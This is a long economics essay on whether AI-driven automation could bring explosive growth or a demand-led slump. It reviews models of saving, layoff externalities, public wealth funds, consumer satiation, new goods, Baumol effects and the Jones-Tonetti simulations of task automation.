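The slump therefore depends on a lack of good investments, while an AI-driven growth explosion assumes there are plenty. The earlier Y = AK economy, where annual output is a third of capital and depreciation is 5%, would grow by about 13% a year if it invested 53.5% of output. Its machines earn 28% a year after depreciation, far above any floor under interest rates. The same saving can cause a boom if firms expect to sell what new machines would make, or can use the machines to build more machines, and a slump if neither is true.

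In the extreme scenario for 2030, saving would probably run short before consumer spending did. Owners of capital would receive extra income equal to about 33% of no-AI GDP in 2030, while the build-out would require extra investment averaging more than half of GDP a year. Owners could not pay for all of it even if they saved all their extra income. Weak consumer spending would then help by freeing workers and materials for construction.

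Demand could become too weak once the AI build-out slows. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which AI raises potential output but reduces the income of workers, who spend most of what they earn. According to a summary of the paper, high investment raises the natural interest rate in the short run, and low spending by workers reduces it in the medium run. If the natural rate falls below zero, the central bank can no longer cut rates far enough, and weak demand depresses output, employment and investment.

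Until then, central banks can do much to prevent a slump. Fornaro and Wolf find that lower interest rates can turn an AI slump into a boom, though at the risk of higher inflation. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (2026), from the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar result in a model where employers find it hard to cut wages. There, AI reduces the demand for labour in the short run and causes unemployment unless the central bank responds. But monetary policy affects the whole economy, so it cannot direct spending to the sectors that AI has hit hardest. Fornaro and Wolf recommend complementing it with employment subsidies and lower taxes on labour, because these support workers' incomes while reducing firms' costs.

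AI currently adds more to US demand than it takes away. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that spending on AI is strong while other parts of GDP are weak. He thinks high share prices have supported the economy even more than data centres have, because shareholders spend more when they feel richer. He considers both sources of demand fragile. A fall in share prices could therefore reduce spending before automation does.

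Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink, because too many extreme assumptions would have to hold at once: machines do almost all work, owners run out of things they want, and governments do nothing while output falls. People have found new things to want in the past, and companies have a strong incentive to invent goods for the rich. Imas still expects weak demand to slow growth, perhaps towards the lower end of current forecasts. That seems reasonable when wages fall faster than investment rises, but less so during a period of rapid building.

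### Layoffs and lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competing firms would keep laying off workers even after seeing that layoffs are costing them customers. Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI system can do the same job for $30. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales.

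With ten equal firms in the industry, the firm that lays off the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further job is harder to automate, and the firm keeps automating until the extra cost of fitting AI to the next job reaches $66.50. The ten firms together would earn the most by stopping at $35, so in this example they automate almost twice as many jobs as would maximize their profits. A monopolist would stop at $35 because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

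No firm gains by limiting automation alone, even if it knows what its rivals will do, and a voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would profit from breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise living standards without changing these incentives. Giving workers shares in the firms would reduce the excess automation but not end it. Only a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result, would bring automation down to the level best for the industry.

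These results are about profits more than growth. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so weaker demand lowers prices, not production. Owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the model does not track what they spend in other industries or invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that some excess automation remains when owners do spend part of their income. But an economy in this trap would have more machines than is good for their owners, so the trap would do little to prevent explosive growth in the number of machines.

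Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes a spiral that could worsen. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, other firms' profits shrink, and those firms turn to AI to cut costs. New kinds of work counteract this. The labour share can hold steady, settle at a lower level or fall to zero, depending on how fast AI improves and new jobs appear. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast. The exact threshold for a collapse deserves little weight, because the equation in Chen's proof implies a different stability condition from the one the paper states.

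Chen estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them have the office jobs most exposed to AI. Layoffs among them would therefore reduce spending more than the same number of layoffs spread across all workers. Their high spending also suggests that they are not close to running out of things to buy, and many of them own the stocks that would gain from automation.

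In February 2026, a fictional memo by Citrini Research, written as if in 2028, brought the fear of a spiral to a wide audience. In its scenario, AI brings record profits, then mass layoffs, and finally "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts while consumers have too little money to spend (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities dismissed the memo as showing ignorance of basic macroeconomics.

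Chen defines ghost GDP as output growth minus labour income growth. It is large in the extreme scenario for 2030, where GDP rises 32% and labour income barely changes. The extra output would still have buyers, mostly companies investing in equipment. Measured GDP and the number of machines would then grow quickly while most people's consumption hardly changed.

### Spreading the ownership of capital

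If owners receive most of the income, making more people owners could address both dangers. Imas proposes a sovereign wealth fund, a public fund that owns shares and other assets and pays every citizen a dividend. Alaska already has one. Citizens would not be allowed to sell their stakes, because otherwise some would lose them through bad luck, bad choices or fraud and have neither wages nor capital.

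Imas's numbers give a rough size for the fund. In the version without investment, people who spend like workers must receive at least 57% of income to keep output from falling. The fund would therefore have to pay out about 12% of output, or a little over a fifth of all capital income, at a labour share of 45.2%, and 52% of output, or 55% of capital income, at a labour share of 5%. For comparison, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers in the extreme scenario.

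Dividends could also reduce saving too much. In the invented economy where workers save 10% of their income and owners save 40%, a labour share of 5% gives a savings rate of 39% and, in the Y = AK example, growth of about 8% a year. If the fund owned 55% of the capital and paid out everything it earned, the savings rate would fall to 23% and growth to under 3%.

The fund can avoid this by reinvesting as much as private owners would. If it kept 40% of its income and paid out the other 60%, citizens would still receive about 31% of output as dividends. The savings rate would be about 42%, slightly higher than without the fund, because citizens would save some of their dividends. Managers could raise the payout when demand was weak and reduce it when machines were scarce, though a government under pressure from voters might find it much harder to reduce the payout than to raise it.

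Transfers between generations could solve the problem in *Robots Are Us*. Sachs and colleagues find that, with suitable redistribution, more productive robots can benefit every generation. The old gain from better machines at first, so a government could tax part of that gain and give the revenue to the young, who would save some of it. Kotlikoff warns that owners might respond by moving their capital abroad, particularly if a few people owned most of the code.

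The government also has to acquire the capital. Imas presents the fund as an alternative to taxes that discourage investment, but unless the state already owns something valuable, it must tax, borrow or require companies to hand over shares. A fifth of US capital is worth about nine months of GDP. A government that set aside 5% of GDP a year would need about 15 years to buy that much, or somewhat less if it reinvested the returns. But in the extreme scenario, the labour share falls to 45% in under four years.

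## Satiation with existing goods and the arrival of new ones

Spreading income more widely supports demand only while people still want more of something. Almost everyone already has enough of some goods. A household with a working refrigerator has little use for a second, however cheap refrigerators become. Such satiation with one good shifts spending to other goods without necessarily reducing the total. If people were satiated with every good, no further purchase would be worth making, and there would be little reason to produce more.

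New goods can keep satiation with existing goods from becoming satiation with consumption as a whole. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, mention Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune and died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods on sale in 1836 would have done little for him, but an antibiotic would have been worth a great deal. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society that consumes only horses. Its economists might well find that well-being levels off as people acquire more horses, but they could not infer from this the value of goods that nobody had invented yet.

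### Artificial light

Artificial light became vastly cheaper and people used far more of it, yet it shrank as a share of spending. Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* uses light to test how well ordinary statistics capture changes in what people consume. According to the summary of his price history in Nautilus' *Drowning in Light* (2014), a citizen of Babylon had to work 41 hours to buy as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour, an American colonist at the time of the Revolution about five hours, and an American in 1992 less than a second.

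*Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, also gives figures for how much light people used. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

| United Kingdom, 2000 compared with 1800 | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of light | less than 1/3,000 |
| Light used per person | 6,500 times |
| GDP per person | 15 times |
| Spending on light per person | about 2.2 times at most |
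| Share of income spent on light | about 1/7 at most |

Light use grew by about 4.5% a year for two centuries, more than three times as fast as income, while light's share of GDP fell by at least six-sevenths.

The economist Luis Garicano, in a passage reprinted in New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025), guessed that people use perhaps 100 times as much light as in 1800. The British figures suggest that this is far too low, though light's share of spending shrinks on either estimate. The economist Arnold Kling replied that light is a poor example because the light bulb was not a technology that would raise productivity everywhere. His objection is fair, because if AI made every good cheaper at the same rate, which goods people had enough of would not matter for growth.

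Light's share of GDP may also not shrink everywhere. Tsao, Waide and Saunders found that data from six continents and three centuries fit a rule in which the use of light is proportional to GDP divided by the cost of light, which would make spending on light a constant share of GDP. Applied to the British figures, the rule predicts a 45,000-fold increase in use per person, about seven times the actual increase. The two results may still be compatible, because a rule that fits data spanning five orders of magnitude can be wrong by a factor of seven in one country. But they have different implications for whether people are close to having enough light.

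### How spending changes with income

When a good gets cheaper, people's total spending on it may rise or fall, depending on how much more of it they buy.

Many goods seem to pass from the first stage to the second. In the nineteenth century, the average family had one or two changes of clothes per person, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. As clothes became cheaper, people bought many more of them and the textile industry grew rapidly. By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had full closets, so further price cuts mostly freed money for health care, education and recreation. Fouquet (2015), in *Lessons from Energy History for Climate Policy*, found a similar pattern for energy services such as heating and transport. Demand responds to income fairly strongly in poor countries, most strongly at middle incomes and less in rich countries.

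A good's contribution to GDP growth shrinks along with its share of spending. If the share falls from 20% to 1%, output of the good must grow 20 times as fast to contribute as much.

None of this shows that people run out of wants. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as things that earlier generations never imagined buying. Imas also argues in *What will be scarce?* that richer people care more about the relationships, status and exclusivity that come with a product. The desire for status may have no limit, since one person can gain it only by getting ahead of another.

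### Taking the gains as leisure

In the 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold and people would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already risen that much, but the working week in rich countries has fallen only from about 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to a little under 40. Keynes had allowed that people might keep working because the desire to be better off than others may be insatiable.

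Leisure could still absorb part of a growth explosion. If productivity grew by 30% a year and people chose to keep their incomes constant, a 40-hour week would shrink to less than three hours within a decade, and GDP would not grow. Past behaviour suggests a much smaller response. Hours have fallen by about 0.3% a year while output per hour has grown by about 2%, so people have taken roughly 15% of the gain as leisure. If they did the same when productivity grew by 30% a year, output would still grow by about 25% a year.

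The economist Basil Halperin told Understanding AI that people would probably work much less in a world of advanced AI, because everything would be so cheap. But if machines did all the work, shorter hours would no longer reduce output. For growth to stop, people would have to choose not to add more machines, which is a decision about saving rather than leisure.

### Productivity that runs ahead of wants

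In Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*, Timothy Lee doubts forecasts of 30% annual growth and points to consumer demand as a limit. The economist Matt Clancy develops the point in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. He expects explosive progress in some sectors, but if people do not want dramatically more of what those sectors produce, it will become cheap and count for little in GDP. Time also limits demand, because people have only so many hours a day to watch films or play games.

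Besiroglu replies that investors will direct money and research towards whatever has become relatively expensive, and so will automate the slow sectors next. Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive, yet US growth has not accelerated for more than a century. They define explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy puts the chance of this at 10–20% if AI could do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu at 65%.

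The demand argument bears more on how long an explosion could last than on whether one could start. At market exchange rates, average world income is about a sixth of the US average. If it grew by 30% a year, it would reach today's US average in about seven years and ten times that level in about 16. During the first seven years, most people would have plenty of familiar things to buy, if they received the income. After that, growth would depend increasingly on goods that few or no people can buy today.

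### A new good that slows GDP growth

New goods solve the problem of satiation for people's well-being. But Trammell (2025) shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that they can also slow GDP growth, even when machines produce everything.

The example has a fixed population and two goods. A person who consumes x₁ units of good 1 and x₂ units of good 2 has utility

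U = ln x₁ + x₂.

An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so its value halves whenever consumption of good 1 doubles, while an extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output, x₁, grows by 2% a year. When x₁ reaches 1, a technological advance automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, the economy's capacity to make either good grows by 30% a year. The two goods cost the same, and beyond the first unit of good 1 people prefer good 2, so they put all the growth into good 2. After 14 years of continuous compounding, they consume 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2. Good 1 therefore accounts for about 1/67 of their spending.

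From then on, output of good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops improving. Each doubling of x₁ halves the price of good 1, so people keep spending 1/67 of their budget on it and buy the same amount of good 2 as before. Weighted by these shares, GDP growth is

100% × 1/67 + 0% × 66/67 = 1.5%.

The official US method, which averages the results at old and new prices, would give about 1.1%.

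| Period | GDP growth if good 2 never existed | GDP growth with good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| Afterwards | 100% | 1.5% |

The economy ends up growing more slowly than it did before automation, even though good 2 has only made people better off. After the 14 years, utility is about 66 with good 2 and about 4 without it. The gap never closes, because each later doubling of good 1 adds the same utility in both cases. But over the next decade, GDP would rise about a thousandfold without good 2 and only 16% with it.

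Explosive GDP growth is still possible in this version, even with good 2. If output of good 1 grew ever faster, GDP would too, at 1/67 of good 1's growth rate. For GDP to grow by 30% a year, output of good 1 would have to grow by about 2,000% a year.

### When one good has a ceiling

With logarithmic utility, there is no limit to the total benefit people can get from good 1. GDP growth falls further if there is a limit. Suppose an extra unit is worth 1/x₁² instead of 1/x₁, so that total utility from good 1 approaches a ceiling. Each doubling of its quantity then cuts its price to a quarter and halves what people spend on it.

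Once output of good 1 has risen tenfold, it accounts for only about 1/670 of spending, and another doubling contributes 0.15% to GDP growth instead of 1.5%. After a thousandfold rise, a doubling contributes 0.0015%.

Accelerating growth in good 1 may not sustain GDP growth. Suppose the good's growth rate rises by 0.3% whenever its output rises by 1%, the same exponent as in the earlier singularity calculations. A thousandfold increase in output then multiplies the growth rate by eight but divides the good's share of spending by a thousand. GDP growth falls towards zero while the output of good 1 becomes infinite in finite time. With this utility function, good 1 could sustain GDP growth only if its growth rate rose at least in proportion to its output.

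These results assume that people consume everything as soon as it is produced, so nobody invests. If firms instead spent heavily on machines that make other machines, and the output of those machines kept doubling, GDP could grow explosively even if consumers had enough of everything the machines could make for them.

### Is this the Baumol effect under another name?

A reader of Trammell's post objected that neither automation nor the novelty of good 2 matters to the result. If people could always have made good 2 but did not want it until they had enough of good 1, GDP growth would still slow once they began to buy it, because spending would shift to a good whose productivity grows slowly (the Baumol effect). On this view the past is a fair guide to the future, since there is no particular reason to expect AI to arrive just as people's tastes shift towards such goods.

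Trammell was happy to call the mechanism "basically Baumol" but noted that people usually use that argument to claim that some goods will always need human workers and will hold the economy back. The standard reply is that no such good seems important enough to do this. That reply doesn't apply to Trammell's example, which needs no human workers. Nor need it be a coincidence that the new good arrives as existing production is automated, because the same technology may make both possible.

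The reader remained doubtful, and asked which products would be impossible to make without full automation even if people had unlimited time to develop them. Such products are hard to name, but the argument only requires that AI introduce goods much sooner than people would have developed them otherwise. Trammell would in any case be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost that automation gives to growth, and adds that new goods could raise GDP growth if their own output grew faster than average.

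### Explosive growth in every good

Trammell has also built a model in which no good ever stagnates, which avoids what may seem a convenient assumption, that good 2 stops improving after 14 years. In this model, the output of each good reaches infinity at a definite date while GDP grows at a constant rate, a result summarized in the title of a related note, "Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP".

Trammell assumes an endless series of goods that become free one after another. The productivity of each good is 1/i, where i is the number of years until it becomes free, so it grows without limit as that date approaches. Consuming x units of a good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. People have a limited budget and spend it only on goods less than a year from becoming free, buying −ln(i) units of each.

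| Years until free | Quantity bought | Share of spending (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

The newest goods grow fast but are too expensive for people to buy many of them. Goods that are about to become free also grow fast, but people have almost enough of them and spend very little on them. In every row, the share of spending multiplied by the growth rate is about 400%, so GDP grows by a constant 400% a year. That figure depends only on the chosen speed of the process. If everything happened 200 times more slowly, GDP would grow by 2% a year and every good would still reach its singularity.

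Trammell compares this to books. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its supply has in effect already exploded. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of old ones. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

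In the model, AI could still raise GDP growth. If robots did everything people would have done, but 100 times faster, goods would become free 100 times as often and GDP growth would rise 100-fold. Growth stays slow only if AI changes which goods the economy develops, not just how fast it develops them. Trammell suggests this might happen because researchers who work on more goods can make less progress on each, and because new goods start out in small quantities, which gives producers less experience to learn from. Both effects are possible, but neither is a general rule. Semiconductors, for example, are a recent invention, yet their output has grown faster than that of many old goods.

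Trammell's own forecast is correspondingly wide. If machines can produce everything, the central estimate is that growth will peak at six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate, though growth could also be slower than it is now. Trammell also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will keep growth from rising more than tenfold. Together, these views put the median peak at about ten times the present rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth.

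### GDP and technical capacity

Slow GDP growth after full automation would show that people were spending most of their money on things whose supply was growing slowly, not that machines could do little. *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* likewise argues that past real GDP growth mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised.

Trammell argues that GDP is a worse guide for comparing possible futures than it seems from the comparisons people usually make. In any given year, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the same goods and are nearly always better places to live. But suppose food production grows by 5% a year, and then people invent the string quartet, whose output grows by 1%. Spending shifts to string quartets and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If people later gave up string quartets, they would have exactly as much food as in an economy that never had them,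 but their measured GDP would be lower. Using fixed prices does not solve the problem, because it can produce explosions that nobody notices, as the calculation of 1998 growth at 1970 prices did.

Slow GDP growth would also be expected if AI proved disappointing, so GDP alone cannot distinguish that outcome from a technological explosion. Energy use and the prices of existing goods could distinguish them more directly. If machines were multiplying rapidly, energy use would probably rise steeply, and many of those prices would collapse relative to wages or other incomes. Trammell recommends energy consumption as a measure of how fast an economy is using up the resources available to it. None of these figures would measure how much better off people were.

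Trammell and Jones try to measure that separately, from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Someone whose life has become more enjoyable, for whatever reason, has more to lose by dying and should pay more to avoid it. Their formula is

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate.

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay per unit of reduced mortality risk. The last two terms correct for changes in how much an extra dollar matters to them. Preliminary results suggest that lifetime utility in the US has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940. The usual method, which assumes that people get steadily less out of the same kinds of consumption, gives only about a doubling. New and better goods could explain the difference.

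But the new measure is not yet reliable. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the estimated growth rate by the same amount, which compounds to a factor of more than two over the period. One of the baseline calculations also implies that lifetime utility has fallen by about 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to reconcile with the new goods that have appeared since then.

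## Spending that shifts to services machines do not provide

In Trammell's example of new goods, machines made everything and GDP growth still slowed. An older worry is about services that only people provide, such as nursing or live music. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth, like farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth take up more of it. If machines made goods ever cheaper, most spending could end up on services whose supply hardly grows.

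### How the Baumol effect works

Take an economy with two sectors, one making automated goods and the other human services, and let p be the price of automated goods relative to services. With σ at 0.5, a 1% fall in p reduces spending on automated goods relative to services by about 0.5%, as with the cheaper cars in the earlier example. In general,

spending on automated goods / spending on services = constant × p^(1−σ).

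When σ is below 1, the sector that gets cheaper loses spending share.

Suppose people initially spend 80% of their money on automated goods and the rest on services, so the ratio of the two is 4. Productivity grows by 30% a year in the automated sector and not at all in services, so p falls by 30% a year. With σ at 0.5 and continuous compounding, the spending ratio after t years is 4 × e^(−0.15t). GDP growth is 30% multiplied by the automated sector's share of spending.

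| Year | Automated share, σ = 0.5 | GDP growth, σ = 0.5 | GDP (start = 1), σ = 0.5 | GDP growth, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 47% | 14% | 7 | 28.4% |
| 20 | 17% | 5% | 17 | 29.6% |
| 30 | 4% | 1.3% | 23 | 29.9% |

Productivity in the automated sector grows by 30% a year, yet after three decades GDP grows more slowly than it does today. GDP also cannot rise above 25 times its starting level. Faster progress in the automated sector would bring the economy to this limit sooner but would not raise it. Only productivity growth in services could raise it, and if that growth were 1% a year, GDP growth would eventually settle at 1%.

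The last column shows the reverse case, where σ is above 1. People respond to cheaper automated goods by spending a larger share of their money on them, so GDP growth rises towards 30%. It cannot go higher because no sector grows faster.

The example assumes that workers and equipment can move into services as the automated sector needs less of them. By the end, services use almost five times as many resources as at the start. If machines already did all the work in the automated sector, there would be no workers to move, and the slowdown would come twice as fast. GDP growth would fall to 5% after ten years, and GDP would never rise more than fivefold.

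### Automating almost everything

The same logic applies to tasks within production. Aghion and colleagues use it to explain why growth can stay moderate even as machines take over nearly all tasks.

Two forces act on the share of income that goes to capital. Machines take over more tasks, which raises it. But as machines become abundant, the tasks they already do become cheap, which lowers it when tasks are complements. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the two forces can balance. Output per worker then grows in the long run at the rate

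x/(1 − σ).

With x at 1% and σ at 0.5, growth is 2% a year. An economy that began with no automation would have automated 63% of its tasks after 100 years and more than 99% after 500, but it would still grow at 2%. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income levels off at around a third, so workers continue to earn about two-thirds of income while doing a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero.

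Growth continues in this economy because each task that machines take over frees workers to concentrate on the shrinking set of remaining tasks, which limit output. Growth stays bounded because x does. If machines took over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate, growth would increase too. Aghion and colleagues concede that economists do not know enough about automation to say which path is more realistic. They find that the same bottlenecks can prevent an explosion when AI automates research.

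### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

Nordhaus separates what consumers buy from how firms produce it. On the demand side, growth rises if consumers shift spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria", the opposite of the slowdown in the first example. It cannot produce a singularity, because GDP can grow no faster than the fastest-growing sector.

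The supply-side route can make growth accelerate without limit. If firms can easily replace labour with computers and software (σ above 1 in production), computers and software eventually earn nearly all income, and the economy approaches Y = AK with A rising. In a simulation with constant labour, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year and σ at 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

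Evidence on consumer demand points to a very small slowdown in growth. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 onwards, and found that the categories with the fastest-falling prices lost a little spending share. This shift has reduced growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But information services such as telecommunications and internet access gained share as they became cheaper.

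Nordhaus proposed six supply-side tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them every month and adds other indicators.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 | Dropped: hard to estimate regularly |
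| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped for now: no regular data |

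Even the two positive tests imply that the singularity is far off. Nordhaus defined it as growth above 20% a year, which happens in the simulation once capital earns about 80% of income. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

The "strong evidence" in the newer data is weaker than it sounds. The Stanford researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect if its trend had stopped in 2010, and call the evidence strong if the latest figures are in the top 5% of that range. An old upward trend can meet this standard just by continuing, and they describe capital's share as such a trend. Of the 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

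Their reason for dropping the capital-output ratio matters for the models in earlier sections. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity. In the economy with Y = AK, however, the ratio equals 1/A, so it falls as machines improve. The ratio might rise while companies build data centres and fall once those data centres transform production.

One of the Stanford indicators is more closely tied to the reinvestment loop. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that pays for capital instead of labour, counting the whole supply chain. If machines could build machines without human help, this share would be 100%. It has been flat or slightly falling.

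Estimates of recent productivity growth conflict. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). Even that rate would be far from the start of an explosion. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent gains to those of 2009, when hours of work fell faster than output, rather than to the 1990s boom, when output accelerated.

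### Seventy years of automation

The US economy has grown by about 2% per person a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and computers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to explain why growth has been so steady and use their explanation to simulate the effects of AI.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every product requires many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so output is limited by the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links". They chose 0.3 because most studies find that σ between capital and labour as a whole is below 1, and σ between tasks should be lower still, since the capital-labour figure also includes the option of automating more tasks.

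Spending on computers is some direct evidence for a low σ. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more abundant, but the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the 1990s boom and has since fallen to 3%. If σ were above 1, the share should have kept rising.

Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which official statistics don't record. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry has needed since at least 1950 and to estimate how much of each one machines had taken over in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

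By the previous model's formula, with σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year raises the productivity of labour by 1.7%/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. The measured rise was 2.3%, so people getting better at the tasks they still do, and all other sources of progress, contributed almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The gap is at least 3 points in every industry they studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

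Better machines alone would not have been enough, because improvements to a fixed set of tasks soon stop mattering. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over a new task after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.)

These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. The abstract of a February version, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the minimum gap at 5 points, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed around half of past growth to automation. The general claim that growth came from using machines for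 more tasks seems much more reliable than any of the numbers.

### What infinite software would add

Suppose AI made software unlimited and free. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the tasks involved now account for a share s of GDP, total output would be multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2%.

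| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The well-known 2% figure uses a higher σ than Jones and Tonetti's own baseline, which implies less than 1%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the 19% figure for cognitive work as a reason to expect modest growth for a decade or two. But with σ at 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP, so the choice of σ matters more than whether AI can do the work.

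The calculation also holds everything else constant, including what displaced workers do. If cognitive workers took manual jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the amount of manual labour would double. With σ at 0.3, the gain would then be 48% instead of 19%. Accountants who became electricians would be slower than experienced electricians, at least at first, so the true gain is probably between 19% and 48%. More saving would increase it, since a richer economy can also build more machines.

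The 2% applies only to the work that software does now. If AI wrote programs that took over other people's jobs, those jobs would count as newly automated tasks, and the relevant s would be much larger.

### Simulated growth to 2060

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. In their model, people always invest 20% of output in capital, so the saving rate does not fall as they get richer. They run two versions of the simulations.

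In the first case, machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.

In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In a newer run in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. The paths with and without these tasks look almost the same for decades, so it is hard to tell from present growth which path the economy is on.

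Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which is roughly

[0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%,

where x is the initial automation rate, 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own work and 3% is the initial growth of total GDP, including population growth. Growth can explode if the result is above 1. It is about 1 for private business, where x is 1.7%, and about 2 for computers, where x is about 4%.

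Private business is therefore almost exactly on the boundary, and by this formula an automation rate of 1.75% a year would put it over. But crossing the boundary would change little for decades, because growth accelerates very slowly when the feedback is only just strong enough. How far AI could push the economy past the boundary matters more than whether it crosses.

### Could automation go much faster?

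Critics mostly accept that weak links limit growth but expect AI to remove them sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation. It argues that σ between tasks stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. That goes a little too far, because if energy or land became the scarce input, σ would still determine how much it held growth back. The limit would probably be looser, though, since people can build more power stations but not more workers.

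Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovation in the model improves all tasks at once in a fixed pattern, whereas Besiroglu expects innovation to target bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it relies on decades of data that predate the recent advances. Coey suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that grows with investment.

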